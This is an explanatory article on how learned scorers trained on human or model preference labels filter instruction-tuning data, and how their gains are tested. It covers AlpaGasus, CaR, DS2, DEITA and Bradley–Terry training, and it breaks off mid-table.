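# Learned Selectors That Filter Instruction-Tuning Data by Human Preference, and How Their Gains Are Tested

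## Why instruction-tuning data are filtered

Instruction tuning is a stage in training large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. It follows pretraining, in which developers train a neural network on an enormous body of raw text to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one). The network learns grammar and facts, among other things, but it is trained only to continue text, so it may follow a question with another question instead of an answer. Instruction tuning trains the same network further on requests paired with the answers it should give.

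An instruction pair consists of a request and an answer. In Alpaca, a public collection from 2023, one request is to translate "Bonne chance" into English, and the answer is "Good luck." Some pairs also include an extra input, such as a sentence to complete or an image to describe. Tuning raises the probability of each token of the answer, given the request, for every pair in the collection, or pool. It does not check whether the answers are good. For example, Alpaca also contains a request to design a company logo whose answer is a placeholder meaning "no output", and tuning on that pair pushes the model towards answering design requests with the placeholder.

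That is the main reason to filter, but *A Survey on Data Selection for Language Models* (Albalak, Elazar and colleagues, 2024) lists others: lowering training costs, keeping test questions out of the training data, and reducing bias and toxicity in the trained model. A filter can be a simple rule or a human reader. From 2023 on, researchers also used models as filters, including models trained to predict which examples people prefer.

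### Where the pools came from

Writing answers by hand is slow. The software company Databricks drew on more than 5,000 contributors to produce Dolly, a pool of 15,000 pairs. Machine generation quickly removed that limit. In *Alpaca*, Taori, Gulrajani and colleagues (2023) gave OpenAI's model text-davinci-003 samples from 175 pairs written by people and had it generate 52,000 similar pairs for less than $500. They then used these pairs to tune LLaMA 7B, a small pretrained model from Meta. In a blind comparison by the five student authors, the tuned model beat text-davinci-003 in 90 cases and lost in 89. Bigger pools followed, such as WizardLM, whose makers had ChatGPT rewrite basic requests into harder and more varied ones until they had 250,000 pairs (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024, *A Survey on Data Selection for LLM Instruction Tuning*).

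At these prices, developers can easily generate far more pairs than anyone will read. Alpaca's generation method came from *Self-Instruct* (2022), which reports a review of 200 random pairs from its own pool. The request, input and answer were all valid in only 54% of them. Taori's team simplified the pipeline, so the figure may differ for Alpaca, but the same kinds of faults appear there. *Self-Instruct* also gives a reason to keep the faulty pairs, which is that most had the right format or were partly correct and could still teach a model something about following instructions. In early 2023, nobody had good evidence on whether such mediocre examples helped a little or hurt a little.

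### LIMA and AlpaGasus

Two results from that year made filtering into a research field. Both used models that are now long outdated.

In *LIMA*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023) tuned the 65-billion-parameter version of LLaMA on 1,000 examples. They wrote 200, took 50 from an existing research collection, and drew 750 from Stack Exchange, wikiHow and Reddit. They used website votes as a guide to human preference. From Stack Exchange they took the top answer to a highly rated question if it scored at least 10, then dropped answers that were too short, too long or written in the first person. Reddit votes tended to reward jokes, so they picked those examples by hand. On 300 test requests, crowd workers tended to prefer the tuned model's answers to those of the same LLaMA model tuned on all 52,000 Alpaca pairs, and they rated its answers equal to or better than GPT-4's in 43% of cases.

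Zhou and colleagues explained this with their Superficial Alignment Hypothesis, which holds that a model acquires almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining, and that tuning teaches it which of the many formats in its pretraining data to use with users. If so, a small set of good examples should be enough, and adding more of the same should help little. Their smaller experiments were consistent with this. When they tuned a 7B model on carefully filtered Stack Exchange answers, using up to sixteen times as many examples did not improve the helpfulness grades that ChatGPT gave. Removing the quality filters while keeping the number of examples at 2,000 lowered the grade by half a point on a six-point scale.

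LIMA's win over Alpaca is weaker evidence for filtering than it looks, because LIMA's examples were not a subset of Alpaca's. They came mostly from people and were longer and more uniform in style, and any of these differences could have contributed to the win. Zhou's team also conceded that assembling the examples by hand was hard to scale up.

Chen, Li and colleagues (2023) dealt with both problems in *AlpaGasus* by automatically filtering Alpaca itself. They had ChatGPT rate the accuracy of the answer in each of the 52,002 pairs from 0 to 5, with an explanation, and kept the 9,229 pairs that scored 4.5 or more, under a fifth of the pool. Then they tuned LLaMA models on these pairs with Alpaca's own training script. GPT-4, acting as judge, preferred the resulting models to ones tuned on the full pool on all four sets of test requests, and training the 7B model took 14 minutes instead of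 80. Because the models being compared differed only in their training pairs, the experiment became the template for much of the later work.

Later evidence supports only part of the hypothesis. *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis* (2024) compares models trained on 1,000 LIMA examples with models trained on 1,000 examples of one task, such as school mathematics. The model trained on mathematics examples was far better at mathematics, but when GPT-4o judged the answers by preference, it chose the LIMA-style model's more often, even though many of them were wrong. A thousand good examples may well be enough to teach a style of answering that judges like, but this is a narrower claim than the original hypothesis. The result also suggests that preference can be a poor measure of other qualities, such as correctness.

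### Filtering examples is not training on preferences

The word "pair" has two meanings in this literature. An instruction pair is one request with one answer, while a preference pair is one request with two answers, one of which a person or a model chose over the other. Filtering instruction pairs removes examples that the model would otherwise learn to imitate, whereas filtering preference pairs removes comparisons before training. Training a model directly on preferences doesn't require filtering. Direct Preference Optimization (DPO), for instance, adjusts the model to make the chosen answer more probable relative to the rejected one.

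A selector learns from human preferences and then picks instruction pairs. The final model is trained only to imitate the answers in those pairs, never on rejected answers, so the preferences affect it indirectly.

*Olmo 3* (2025), the report on a fully open model family from the Allen Institute for AI, covers all three operations and shows that they need different standards, because an answer that is useless as an instruction example can still be useful in a preference pair. For the reasoning version of the model, the developers filtered about 2.3 million instruction examples. They later filtered preference pairs for DPO, but only on the chosen side, reasoning that a bad rejected answer can provide a useful contrast. At that stage, training the model further to imitate answers from another model, Qwen3 32B, made it worse. Training it on preference pairs that contrasted answers from Qwen3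 32B with even poorer ones from a tiny model improved it.

### The process in six steps

Work on learned selectors mostly follows the same sequence of steps, which three instruction-response pairs from the Alpaca pool can illustrate. The first is the "Bonne chance" translation. The second is a question about whether a banana is animal or vegetable, with the answer "Animal: No, it's a vegetable." The third is a request to compare commercial and investment banks, answered with a competent paragraph.

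1. Label. People, or a model standing in for them, compare examples and record which is better. Each record is a preference label. Most labellers would presumably put the translation above the banana, though a lot depends on who they are and what they have to look for.

2. Score. Researchers train a model, the scorer, to give each instruction pair a number for its quality. A scorer that learns from preference labels to give the preferred item the higher number is a reward model. AlpaGasus skipped the labels and the training, and used ChatGPT's ratings as they came: 5.0 for the translation, 4.0 for the banks, 2.0 for the banana. The explanations are worth reading. ChatGPT marked the banana down for calling it an animal, when the answer, clumsy as it is, settles on vegetable. It marked the banks down for lack of detail, when the question was about accuracy.

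3. Select. A rule turns the scores into a subset. With a cut-off of 4.5, the translation stays and the other two go. Other rules fix a budget, meaning the number or share of pairs to keep, or force some spread of topics. Albalak and colleagues divide every selection method into these same two parts, a function that assigns value and a mechanism that acts on it. The two together make a selector.

4. Train. Researchers tune copies of one pretrained model on different data: the selected subset, the whole pool (which gives the full-data model), and a random subset of the same size (the random baseline). Everything else should stay fixed.

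5. Compare. The tuned models answer new requests, and people or an LLM judge, a language model with the same task, decide which answer is better. When three people compared the 13B versions of AlpaGasus and Alpaca on 160 requests, AlpaGasus won 63, lost 33 and tied 64. A common summary is the winning score, 1 plus wins minus losses over all comparisons, where 1 means parity. Here it is 1 + (63 − 33)/160, or about 1.19.

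6. Audit. Researchers check what the filter removed, and whether the gain has a duller explanation than good taste, such as longer answers or luck. AlpaGasus had discarded programming examples at an above-average rate, and its model showed no advantage at writing code.

### What open recipes do now

Several developers have published their post-training recipes (everything after pretraining) in enough detail to show how they filter. They appear to rely mostly on rules and tests. The Olmo developers removed examples with unclear licences, unfinished reasoning, heavy repetition or mentions of other companies' models, ran test cases against code, and reduced the number of off-topic requests such as bare greetings. *Qwen3-Coder-Next Technical Report* (2026) describes an agent that checks candidate solutions and removes code that doesn't work. In *Rufus-Air*, Chang, Cheng and colleagues at Amazon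 (2026) combined 17 public datasets into 9.01 million examples, checked format and length, and searched for overlap with benchmark questions. The overlap search removed 4,187 examples, fewer than one in two thousand. They call this stage "a capability-building stage, not a warm-up", which is close to the opposite of LIMA's position. The difference is probably due in part to the data, since their examples include long mathematical reasoning and extended sessions with software tools, while LIMA's were mostly single answers in prose.

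Developers use learned judges where no test can decide whether an example is good. For chat data, NVIDIA's *Nemotron 3 Ultra* (2026) recipe uses another model to generate several answers to each request and a reward model to pick the best. This is the closest recent method to the selectors described above, but it chooses among answers to one request rather than among the pairs of a finished pool. NVIDIA also used an LLM judge to screen science examples for format and quality of reasoning. *Palmyra x6 Technical Report* (2026) describes a panel of two language models that decides whether to keep, rewrite or remove each recorded session of tool use. Some filtering still involves people. According to *An Engineering Journey Training Large Language Models at Scale on Alps* (2026), volunteers labelled a representative sample for the Swiss model Apertus to calibrate the automatic classifier that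 labelled the rest.

Length rules show how much the right filter depends on the purpose. For *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026), NVIDIA dropped every reasoning answer shorter than 5,000 tokens to concentrate on developed, multi-step reasoning. The same rule would delete practically all of Alpaca. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (2026) advises against using any single metric as a universal filter, partly because a metric can underweight short answers that are correct and useful.

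The other large difference from 2023 is scale. Ivison, Zhang and colleagues (2025) note in *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* that researchers typically test selectors by picking around 10,000 examples from pools of 100,000 to 200,000, while developers of deployed models often train on hundreds of thousands or millions of examples. They also note that many published methods do worse than random selection at the larger scale.

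## What counts as a good example, and who decides

A scorer is trained on quality labels, so someone must first decide what counts as good. Researchers have collected labels that mean different things by hiring experts to rewrite poor examples, asking people to rank several candidates, and asking language models for ratings.

### Experts who rewrite

CaR (Clustering and Ranking), a 2024 selector, takes its labels from an earlier project that aimed to repair Alpaca rather than filter it. In *Automatic Instruction Optimization for Open-source LLM Instruction Tuning*, Liu, Tao and colleagues (2023) at Huawei drew 6,000 random pairs from Alpaca and gave them to 17 language professionals with an average of 11 years' experience in jobs such as translating, editing and proofreading. They set aside 1,088 pairs, mostly because the request lacked something essential, such as the article it referred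 to, or because it lay outside their expertise, such as the chords of an E minor scale. They found fault with 46.8% of the rest, or 2,301 pairs, and rewrote them. The work took 129 person-days.

The experts worked from a written scale with nine dimensions. An unsafe answer scores at most 40 out of 100, while one that is safe, correct, relevant, complete and readable can reach 80. The remaining 20 points are for richness and for a warm tone that suits the user. When experts found a fault in a pair, they had to do more than correct it and keep revising until the pair would score at least 95.

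In *Clustering and Ranking*, Ge, Liu and colleagues (2024), a team that overlaps with the first, turned these rewrites into preference labels. They labeled the revised version of each pair as preferred and the original, which OpenAI's text-davinci-003 wrote, as rejected. They report 3,751 revised pairs, more than the 2,301 in the earlier paper, so the two papers either count differently or use different versions of the data. They kept the 2,541 pairs in which the experts had clearly changed the text, as measured by edit distance, the number of single-character changes needed to turn one text into the other. They held back a tenth of these pairs, about 254, for testing.

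These labels mark the rewritten pair as preferred because an expert rewrote it, without requiring anyone to compare it with the original. This inference is probably right most of the time, since professionals whose work is checked seldom make a text worse. But the labels give the same weight to correcting a false statement as to making an opening line friendlier.

### Students who rank

Huang, Liu and colleagues (2024) collected comparisons directly for *Align2LLaVA*, a selector for questions and answers about photographs. Language models had written these questions and answers, some without access to the photographs; a text-only GPT-4 worked from captions and object coordinates. For 960 images, Huang's team had this model and GPT-4V, which accepts images as input, write alternatives to an existing question or answer. This produced 960 sets of answers but only 800 sets of questions, because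 requests for a plain description came from a fixed list and so had no alternatives to rank.

Seven computer science students ranked the sets by these written criteria:

| Criterion | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Fits the image and general knowledge | The same, without factual errors or contradictions |
| Fluency | Grammatical, clear and coherent | No separate rule |
| Relevance | Requires the image, but does not give away its contents | Keeps to the question and the image |
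| Completeness | No separate rule | "Exhaustive", with as much relevant detail from the image as possible |
| Reasoning | No separate rule | Clear and correct, preferably step by step |
| Variety | In a conversation, moves from simple to complex without repetition | No separate rule |

Some criteria are closer to facts than to preferences. For example, a student can check whether a question is answerable without the photograph, which a text-only model cannot do reliably. Human labels seem most clearly worth their cost for criteria like this. Other criteria, such as how much detail is enough, depend more on taste.

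Ranking also saves effort, since one ranking of six answers yields 15 pairwise comparisons. But all 15 come from one person's judgement, so they provide less evidence than 15 separate opinions. One student ranked each set, and two or three others reviewed the ranking. Review catches careless mistakes, but it doesn't show how often two students would have agreed working independently. Huang and colleagues concede that the annotators' subjectivity can still introduce discrepancies.

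The CaR and Align2LLaVA labels are limited in a more basic way because they only compare versions of one instruction pair, or questions and answers about one image. No expert or student compared examples across requests, but a selector has to decide, say, whether a translation of "Bonne chance" belongs in the training set more than a paragraph on investment banks does. The scorer has to extrapolate from "this is a better answer to the same question" to "this is a better training example", and we can't tell from the labels whether it does so well.

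### Language models in place of experts

At their pace, Liu's experts would need about 1,100 person-days to go through all 52,000 Alpaca pairs. A language model can rate the pool far more cheaply, as ChatGPT did for AlpaGasus, but its ratings may differ from those of the people it replaces.

Ge and colleagues tested this by asking GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 to score the original and revised versions in their held-out pairs from 1 to 10. GPT-4 agreed with the experts on 63.19% of pairs and GPT-3.5 on 57.48%, where guessing would give 50%. With about 254 pairs, the margin of error is roughly six percentage points either way, so GPT-3.5 may have done little better than guessing. In 62.2% of its errors, or about 23% of all test pairs, GPT-4 favoured the original machine text. In the rest, it missed subtle changes by the experts.

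Ge and colleagues take this as a sign that GPT models rate text more highly when it resembles their own. That is plausible, since text-davinci-003 came from the same company, but there are other possible reasons. The prompt covered helpfulness, relevance, accuracy and level of detail, whereas the experts worked from nine dimensions that included warmth. A person who saw only the short prompt might also have disagreed with the experts fairly often. Some of the labels are presumably wrong too, given how the researchers inferred them.

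In a smaller test, language experts directly compared two models' answers to each of 80 requests. GPT-4 agreed with their verdicts 65% of the time and GPT-3.5 agreed 56.25% of the time, so using rewrites as labels can't be the only cause of the disagreement. These percentages aren't strictly comparable with the earlier ones, because this test seems to have allowed ties.

Both models are now old, but newer ones still disagree with human judges in some settings. In *Expert Evaluation of Clinical AI Tools on Real Point-of-Care Clinical Queries* (2026), medical specialists and language models made the same blind comparisons of AI answers to clinicians' questions. The models generally agreed with the specialists about which AI system was best, but not about the order of the others. Kendall's tau measures agreement between two rankings, from 1 (identical) to −1 (reversed). On average it was 0.467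 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 0.267 for Claude Opus 4.8 and −0.200 for GPT-5.5, which strongly favoured its own answers. So the self-preference that Ge's team suspected in GPT-4 still appears in a much stronger model, at least in this setting.

Other results are more favorable to the models. *CQA-Eval* (2025), which also concerns medical answers, reports that GPT-4o could agree with experts on correctness and relevance at least as well as the experts agreed with one another. This comparison matters because experts disagree too. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), a study of emotional support from chatbots, two experts rated the same 60 cases. Their agreement, measured by Cohen's kappa and related statistics (0 is chance, 1 is perfect), ranged from 0.80 on whether a reply soothes to 0.40 on a criterion called "Endorse". Two language models scored between 0.63 and 0.72 against the experts' average ratings.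 Averaging removes some of each expert's quirks and makes the target easier to match, so these scores don't show that the models are better judges than the experts.

GPT-4's 63% is hard to interpret for the same reason. It is a poor result if two of Liu's experts, working separately, would have agreed on 95% of the pairs, but close to the ceiling if they would have agreed on 70%. *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (2026) similarly objects to replacing people based on one agreement figure, because agreement usually varies with the type of item, the subject and the criterion. It recommends collecting human ratings on a carefully chosen subsample and supplementing them with cheap machine ratings.

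### Correcting noisy ratings

A model's ratings can be inconsistent as well as biased. In *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems*, Pang, Wei and colleagues (2024) had three models rate 300,000 examples from five pools, including Alpaca. Three of the examples have almost identical prompts, each requesting three applications of artificial intelligence, and nearly interchangeable answers. GPT-4o-mini rated them 4, 3 and 1 on a scale from 0 to 5.

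Pang's team developed a method, DS2, that estimates how often a rater errs without knowing any of the correct ratings. It assumes that each example has a true score *i*, which nobody can see, and a rating *j*, which the model gives. The score transition matrix *T* holds the probability of each combination:

*T(i, j)* = P(rating is *j*, given that the true score is *i*)

With scores from 0 to 5, the matrix has six rows and six columns. A perfect rater's matrix would have ones on the diagonal and zeros everywhere else.

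DS2 estimates *T* by comparing each example's rating with those of its neighbours. An embedding model converts each example into a list of numbers, so that texts with similar content are close together. DS2 then assumes that an example and its two nearest neighbours have the same true score. If they do, their ratings are three attempts to measure that score, and DS2 can estimate the error rates from how the ratings disagree.

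A made-up case with only two scores, low and high, shows how this works. Suppose that 600 of 1,000 examples are truly low and 400 truly high, and that the rater has this transition matrix:

| | Rated low | Rated high |
|---|---|---|
| Truly low | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Truly high | 0.1 | 0.9 |

Researchers see neither the true scores nor the matrix. They can only count how often the rater gives "high" to one example, to an example and one neighbour, and to an example and both neighbours:

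- One: 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.48
- Two: 0.4 × 0.9² + 0.6 × 0.2² = 0.348
- Three: 0.4 × 0.9³ + 0.6 × 0.2³ = 0.2964

They know the three totals on the right and need to find three unknowns: the share of examples that are truly high, the chance that a truly high example gets a high rating, and the chance that a truly low one does. Solving the equations gives the correct values, 0.4, 0.9 and 0.2. Swapping high and low gives a second solution that fits equally well, so they must also assume that the rater is right more often than wrong. Six scores add more unknowns and equations, but the principle is the same.

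The matrix describes the rater's overall errors, but DS2 still has to find the individual mistakes. Bayes' rule gives the expected number of mistakes at each rating. In the example, the rater rates 480 examples high, and 120 of these (600 × 0.2) are truly low. DS2 would flag 120 high ratings, starting with those that agree least with the neighbours' ratings, and replace each with the most common rating among its neighbours.

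Some of these flags will be wrong. If DS2 looked at only two neighbours per example, about 80 of the high-rated examples would have two low-rated neighbours, and 77 of those would be real errors. The other 40 flags would have to come from about 103 examples with one high-rated and one low-rated neighbour, of which only about 38 are errors. About three-quarters of the flags would therefore be right. The full method also withholds some corrections, because ratings of 3 are so common that comparison with neighbours tends to lower good examples to 3. Even so, Pang and colleagues report fewer high ratings and many more 3s after correction.

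The method assumes that neighbouring examples have the same true score, which may not hold for text. "15% of 500 is 75" and "15% of 500 is 70" are almost the same string, but only one is correct. Pang and colleagues acknowledge that a single word can reverse a text's meaning, but argue that the method can tolerate some violations because it averages over the whole pool. They add that earlier work on images got good results even when 20% of the examples broke the assumption. Without true scores, they cannot measure how often the assumption fails for text.

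They also point out that neighbours' ratings are usually close. Before correction, the average gap between an example's rating and its neighbours' was at most one point for 81.0% of examples rated by GPT-4o-mini and 58.3% of those rated by LLaMA-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model. Correction raised the LLaMA figure to 78.8%, but it works by moving ratings towards those of the neighbours, so the rise is not independent evidence that the assumption holds. The training results are somewhat better evidence. LLaMA-3.1-8B averaged 0.4 to 1.2 points higher on five benchmarks, depending on the rater, when it was tuned on examples chosen with corrected ratings rather than raw ones.

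Shared errors are a more serious problem. The equations treat the rater's mistakes on neighbouring examples as independent. If the rater in the example above always made the same mistake on all three neighbours, all three counts would be 0.48, and the equations would imply that it never errs. A bias towards machine-like prose would probably produce errors of this kind, because if GPT-4 overrates one such answer, it will tend to overrate neighbouring answers too. DS2 can make a rater more consistent, but it can't detect a consistent bias. It also assumes that the error rates are the same for every kind of example, which Pang and colleagues admit may be too strong.

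DS2 prompts models to judge rarity, complexity and informativeness, but the prompt doesn't mention accuracy. Pang's team argue that this helps the method, because neighbours are more likely to match on broad qualities than on correctness. But correcting a rating may then bring it closer to a "true score" that doesn't reflect what a human reader wants. In one of their own examples, the model gave a 5 to an answer denying that Donald Trump was shot in 2024, while a person gave it a 1 because it was false.

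### Whose preference it is

In CaR, "human preference" means the judgement of only 17 language professionals, and in Align2LLaVA, that of only seven students. Larger labelling efforts can also reflect a narrow range of views. For *Judge's Verdict* (2025), a test of language models as judges, three annotators labelled each of 1,994 samples, and the paper cautions that the labels may reflect the cultural and linguistic outlook of a North American group.

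The guideline probably matters even more than the number of people. Liu's experts and Huang's students applied rules that the researchers had written, which is closer to marking exams than to expressing a preference. Rules are useful because untutored preferences can reward the wrong things, as the LIMA team found when Reddit votes favoured jokes, and a shared standard should make labels more consistent. But the researchers then decide much of what the scorer will learn before labelling starts. Liu's scale gives points for empathy, for example, but a panel of programmers who wanted only a single command would give the same answers different, equally human labels.

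The annotators' knowledge also limits what the labels cover. Of the pairs that Liu's experts set aside, about 300 were too specialised for them to judge. Excluding these was sensible, since a linguist's guess about music theory is unreliable. But a scorer trained on the remaining labels still has to score specialised pairs when it filters the full pool, and it has few expert judgements of that kind to learn from. Huang and colleagues recognise the general problem and say that their method would need new human labels for each new domain.

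### Why the criteria favour long answers

Completeness and step-by-step reasoning are less neutral criteria than they sound, because satisfying them usually takes more words. When Liu and colleagues sorted the experts' revisions of answers by main purpose, 43.7% added angles, explanations, background or reasoning, and only 6.7% corrected errors of fact, arithmetic or common sense. These labels therefore give a scorer many more examples of fuller answers preferred over thinner ones than of correct answers preferred over incorrect ones.

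The 95-point target also pushes experts toward richer answers. "Good luck" is a perfect translation of "Bonne chance", but on a literal reading of the scale it cannot score above 80 without some richness or warmth. Experts didn't have to revise pairs they found nothing wrong with, so many short answers presumably stayed as they were. But when a short answer did need work, experts had to make it richer as well as correct.

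Liu and colleagues also trained a model to imitate the experts' rewrites and used it to revise Alpaca, which raised the average answer length from 43.9 to 143.1 words. This probably overstates how much the experts themselves lengthened answers, because the team trained the model on the 30% of revisions with the largest edits and prompted it for more detail and more logical steps. Still, the result shows how easily a model trained on expert revisions like these can learn to make answers longer.

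The same tendency appears in the other projects. One of Huang's image questions asks whether people are walking in the street after the rain. Two answers both said yes, and the annotators preferred the 35-word one, which included speculation that the people are residents or visitors on their way to shops and restaurants, to the 23-word one. In the DS2 project, a human reviewer gave 3 out of 5 to a sentence about a girl paddling a canoe at sunrise, commenting "Decent but lacking detail", although the request was for a single sentence containing three given words. These are individual cases, but they fit the guidelines.

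Both guidelines are meant to limit length. Huang's students had to penalise irrelevant information, and Liu's scale favours concise language without redundancy. Longer answers are also often better, especially in Alpaca, where many answers are too brief to explain anything. More detail improves a comparison of two kinds of bank, for example. But when the preferred answer is usually both better and longer, a scorer can fit the labels by learning to recognise either quality or length. Ge and colleagues suspect that their scorer learned the experts' preference for detailed reasoning. To separate the two, researchers would need comparisons between answers of similar length, and enough cases in which the shorter answer wins.

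## Training a scorer on preference labels

A preference label records only that one item beat another, but a selector needs a score for every instruction pair in the pool. Researchers usually derive these scores from the labels with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical model of paired contests. It gives each item a hidden strength and assumes that the chance of winning depends only on the difference between the two strengths.

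### From comparisons to scores

Call the preferred item's score *p* and the rejected item's score *r*. Under the model, the probability that a labeller makes the recorded choice is

eᵖ / (eᵖ + eʳ) = 1 / (1 + e^(r − p)) = σ(p − r)

where σ, the sigmoid, converts any number into a probability between 0 and 1. Equal scores give 50%, a lead of 1 gives 73%, and a lead of 3 gives 95%.

Training looks for the scores that make all the recorded choices as probable as possible. If the choices are independent, their joint probability is a product. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and a minus sign turns the search for a maximum into a search for a minimum. Each comparison then contributes

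loss = −log σ(p − r)

One of the mistakes that Huang and colleagues print for their question scorer shows what an update does. The photograph shows a city street with a horse and a car. The students preferred a question about what tradition or practice one could observe there. The other candidate asked about a possible transport conflict and mentioned both the horse and the car, which gives away what the image contains. The scorer gave the preferred question 4.3 and the other 4.8. Suppose this pair came up in training:

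- The difference is −0.5, and σ(−0.5) is 0.378. The scorer gives the students' actual choice a 38% chance, for a loss of 0.974.
- The slope of the loss is −(1 − 0.378) = −0.622 for the preferred score and +0.622 for the rejected one.
- Training moves against the slope. With a step size of 0.5, the preferred score rises by 0.311 to 4.611, and the other falls by the same amount to 4.489.
- The order is now right, and the loss is down to 0.634.

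If the preferred question had already led by 3, the slope would have been only 0.047 and the scores would hardly have moved. Most of the learning therefore comes from pairs that the scorer ranks wrongly or scores almost equally. In practice the scores are outputs of a neural network, so an update changes the network's weights and also shifts the scores of similar examples, which is what allows the scorer to rate examples that people haven't labelled.

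The loss formulas printed in the Align2LLaVA paper leave out the score of the rejected question or answer. For the question scorer *f*, an image *I*, a preferred question *Qᵢ* and a rejected question *Qⱼ*, the paper gives −log σ(f(I, Qᵢ)) instead of the standard −log σ(f(I, Qᵢ) − f(I, Qⱼ)). A scorer could bring the printed loss close to zero by giving every question a very high score. The omission is probably a misprint, because Huang and colleagues describe a pairwise ranking loss modelled on the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, and their scorers rank new pairs somewhat better than chance.

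### Scorers built on human comparisons

CaR's scorer learned from expert rewrites, but neither of its two versions used this loss. Ge and colleagues started from Comet, a framework for estimating the quality of translations, and from XLM-RoBERTa large, a pretrained text encoder with about 550 million parameters. Their first version converted the request, the expert's answer and the original answer into three vectors, and trained the encoder with a triplet margin loss:

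loss = max(0, d(request, better answer) − d(request, worse answer) + m)

*d* is the distance between two vectors and *m* is a fixed margin. The loss reaches zero once the better answer is at least *m* closer to the request than the worse one. This version picked the expert's text in 72.44% of the held-out pairs. Ge and colleagues think it fell short because the experts had also improved the inputs, and the design uses the request and its input as a fixed anchor for both answers.

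The final version takes the request, input and answer as one text and returns one number. Ge's team trained it with mean squared error, the average squared gap between the score and a target. The labels only mark each text as expert-revised or original, so the natural targets are 1 and 0. This makes the model closer to a detector of expert-revised text than to a scorer trained on differences. It was right in 214 of 254 held-out pairs (84.25%), with a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points.

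A detector could do well on that test by recognising the experts' habits, such as warmer openings. Ge's smaller test, on 80 requests, is a better guide because the experts had rewritten neither answer. The final version agreed with them 78.12% of the time, and the first version only 45.00%. The team counted score gaps below 0.01 as ties, so guessing would not score exactly 50%, and the first version may not have been worse than chance. The margin of error on the 78% figure is about nine points. Even so, the final version clearly generalised to new material much better.

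A small scorer is also cheap to run. Ge and colleagues put the cost of scoring Alpaca at 2 cents, compared with $12.66 for ChatGPT's ratings. The 2-cent figure excludes the 129 person-days of expert work behind the labels.

Huang and colleagues trained two reward models, because a good question can have a bad answer and the reverse. Both are copies of LLaVA-1.5-7B, an open model that accepts images and text. The team replaced the part that predicts the next token with one that outputs a single number. The question scorer trained on comparisons from 700 images and the answer scorer on comparisons from 800, which took eight and nine hours on four consumer graphics cards. On held-out images, 100 for questions and 160 for answers, they compared the two scorers with CLIP, an older model that measures how well a text matches an image:

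| Scorer | Questions | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 44.6% | 51.5% |
| Reward models | 60.6% | 65.1% |

CLIP probably did poorly on questions because the guidelines penalise questions that reveal what is in the picture, and the wording of those questions matches the picture best. The reward models learned something that image matching can't provide, but they still got more than a third of the comparisons wrong.

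Huang's team argue that these errors do little harm because the misranked items tend to be similar in quality and to get close scores. That holds for some, but not all, of the four failures they print. In one, two answers scored 13.3 and 13.6, which under the loss means 57% confidence in the wrong answer. In another, two sets of questions about a restaurant look much alike, but they scored 7.5 and 8.6, which is not a near tie because it means 75% confidence in the wrong set.

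A team can also avoid collecting labels by using an existing reward model. *MoDS* (Du, Zong and Zhang, 2023) used one from OpenAssistant, an open chatbot project, whose developers had trained it on four kinds of human feedback but had not designed it to filter instruction data. The model gave 6.44 to a competent one-sentence definition of economics and −3.09 to the claim that 2³ + 3² equals 11. The correct answer is 17, so the low score is deserved, but it may reflect the bareness of the answer as much as the error. Scoring "17" for the same request would show how much the error contributed.

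### Scorers built on a model's judgements

The other designs use language models in place of people. To build their selector DEITA, described in *What Makes Good Data for Alignment?*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2023) started with 2,000 examples from Alpaca. ChatGPT rewrote each request five times, making it harder each time by adding constraints or requiring more reasoning, then ranked and scored all six versions together. The team trained LLaMA 7B to predict these complexity scores from the request alone. They built a quality scorer in the same way, except that ChatGPT repeatedly improved the answer and the scorer reads both the request and the answer.

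ChatGPT separated the versions more clearly when it saw them all at once. It rated four versions of a request for a birthday wish 8, 8, 7 and 8 for complexity when it saw them one at a time, but 1, 2, 4 and 6 when it ranked them together. The team used each approach to pick 6,000 examples from the same pool of 50,000, trained LLaMA 13B on them, and had GPT-4 grade the results out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of test conversations. When the pool was already good, the model trained on the learned quality scorer's picks scored 5.85, compared with 5.61 for direct ratings. With a weaker pool, the scores were 5.29 and 4.44.

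It is less clear what the quality scorer learned. One seed asks for the title of a book about a political movement in the 1940s. ChatGPT's rewrites drop half of the book's title and add sentences calling the book comprehensive, valuable and a must-read. All four printed versions got 4.5 for accuracy when rated separately, but when ranked together they got scores rising from 2 to 5. Ranking gave a finer scale, but in this case it rewarded padding.

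In *IterSelectTune*, Song, Liu and colleagues (2024) trained a small classifier, BERT-base, to predict from a request alone whether the model would struggle with it before fine-tuning. To get labels, they had the base model, LLaMA 2 7B, answer a sample of requests, and GPT-4 scored each answer and the one already in the data pool from 1 to 10. They labelled a request "easy" if the base model's answer scored higher and "hard" otherwise, so ties counted as hard. They collected 400 new labels in each round of training. After the first round, they chose requests that looked hard based on the classifier's predictions and their similarity to known hard requests. They stopped when the classifier's accuracy on held-out labels passed 95%.

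That figure is less impressive than it sounds, because it should be compared with the share of hard requests in the batch, not with 50%. An untuned model will often lose to the pool's answer, and the later rounds deliberately select requests where it should lose. If 95% of a batch is hard, a classifier that always predicts "hard" is 95% accurate. With a fifth of the 400 labels held out, each round's accuracy would also be measured on only about 80 requests. The classifier isn't given the pool's answer, so it can't distinguish a good answer from a bad one to the same request.

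Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *CROWDSELECT*, trained no scorer of their own. They used a public collection of 100,000 requests, each with answers from 19 language models and scores for those answers from existing reward models. From these scores they calculated three numbers for each request:

- Difficulty is minus the average score, so requests that most models answer badly rank high.
- Separability is the variance of the scores, which is high when some models do well and others badly.
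- Stability measures how closely the scores follow model size within each family of models, using a rank correlation averaged over the families.

They then kept 1,000 requests, each with its highest-scoring answer. The choice of reward model considerably affected the trained models, and no reward model was best on every measure.

### What comparisons within one request leave open

The pairwise loss depends only on the difference *p* − *r*. If every comparison is between two answers to the same request, adding a constant to all the scores for that request doesn't change the loss, and the constant can be different for each request. Such data therefore can't determine how answers to different requests compare.

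A made-up case shows the consequences. Suppose that labellers compared two translations of "Bonne chance" and, separately, two answers about commercial and investment banks:

| Answer | Scorer A | Scorer B |
|---|---|---|
| "Good luck" (preferred) | 1.0 | 6.0 |
| "Good chance" (rejected) | −1.0 | 4.0 |
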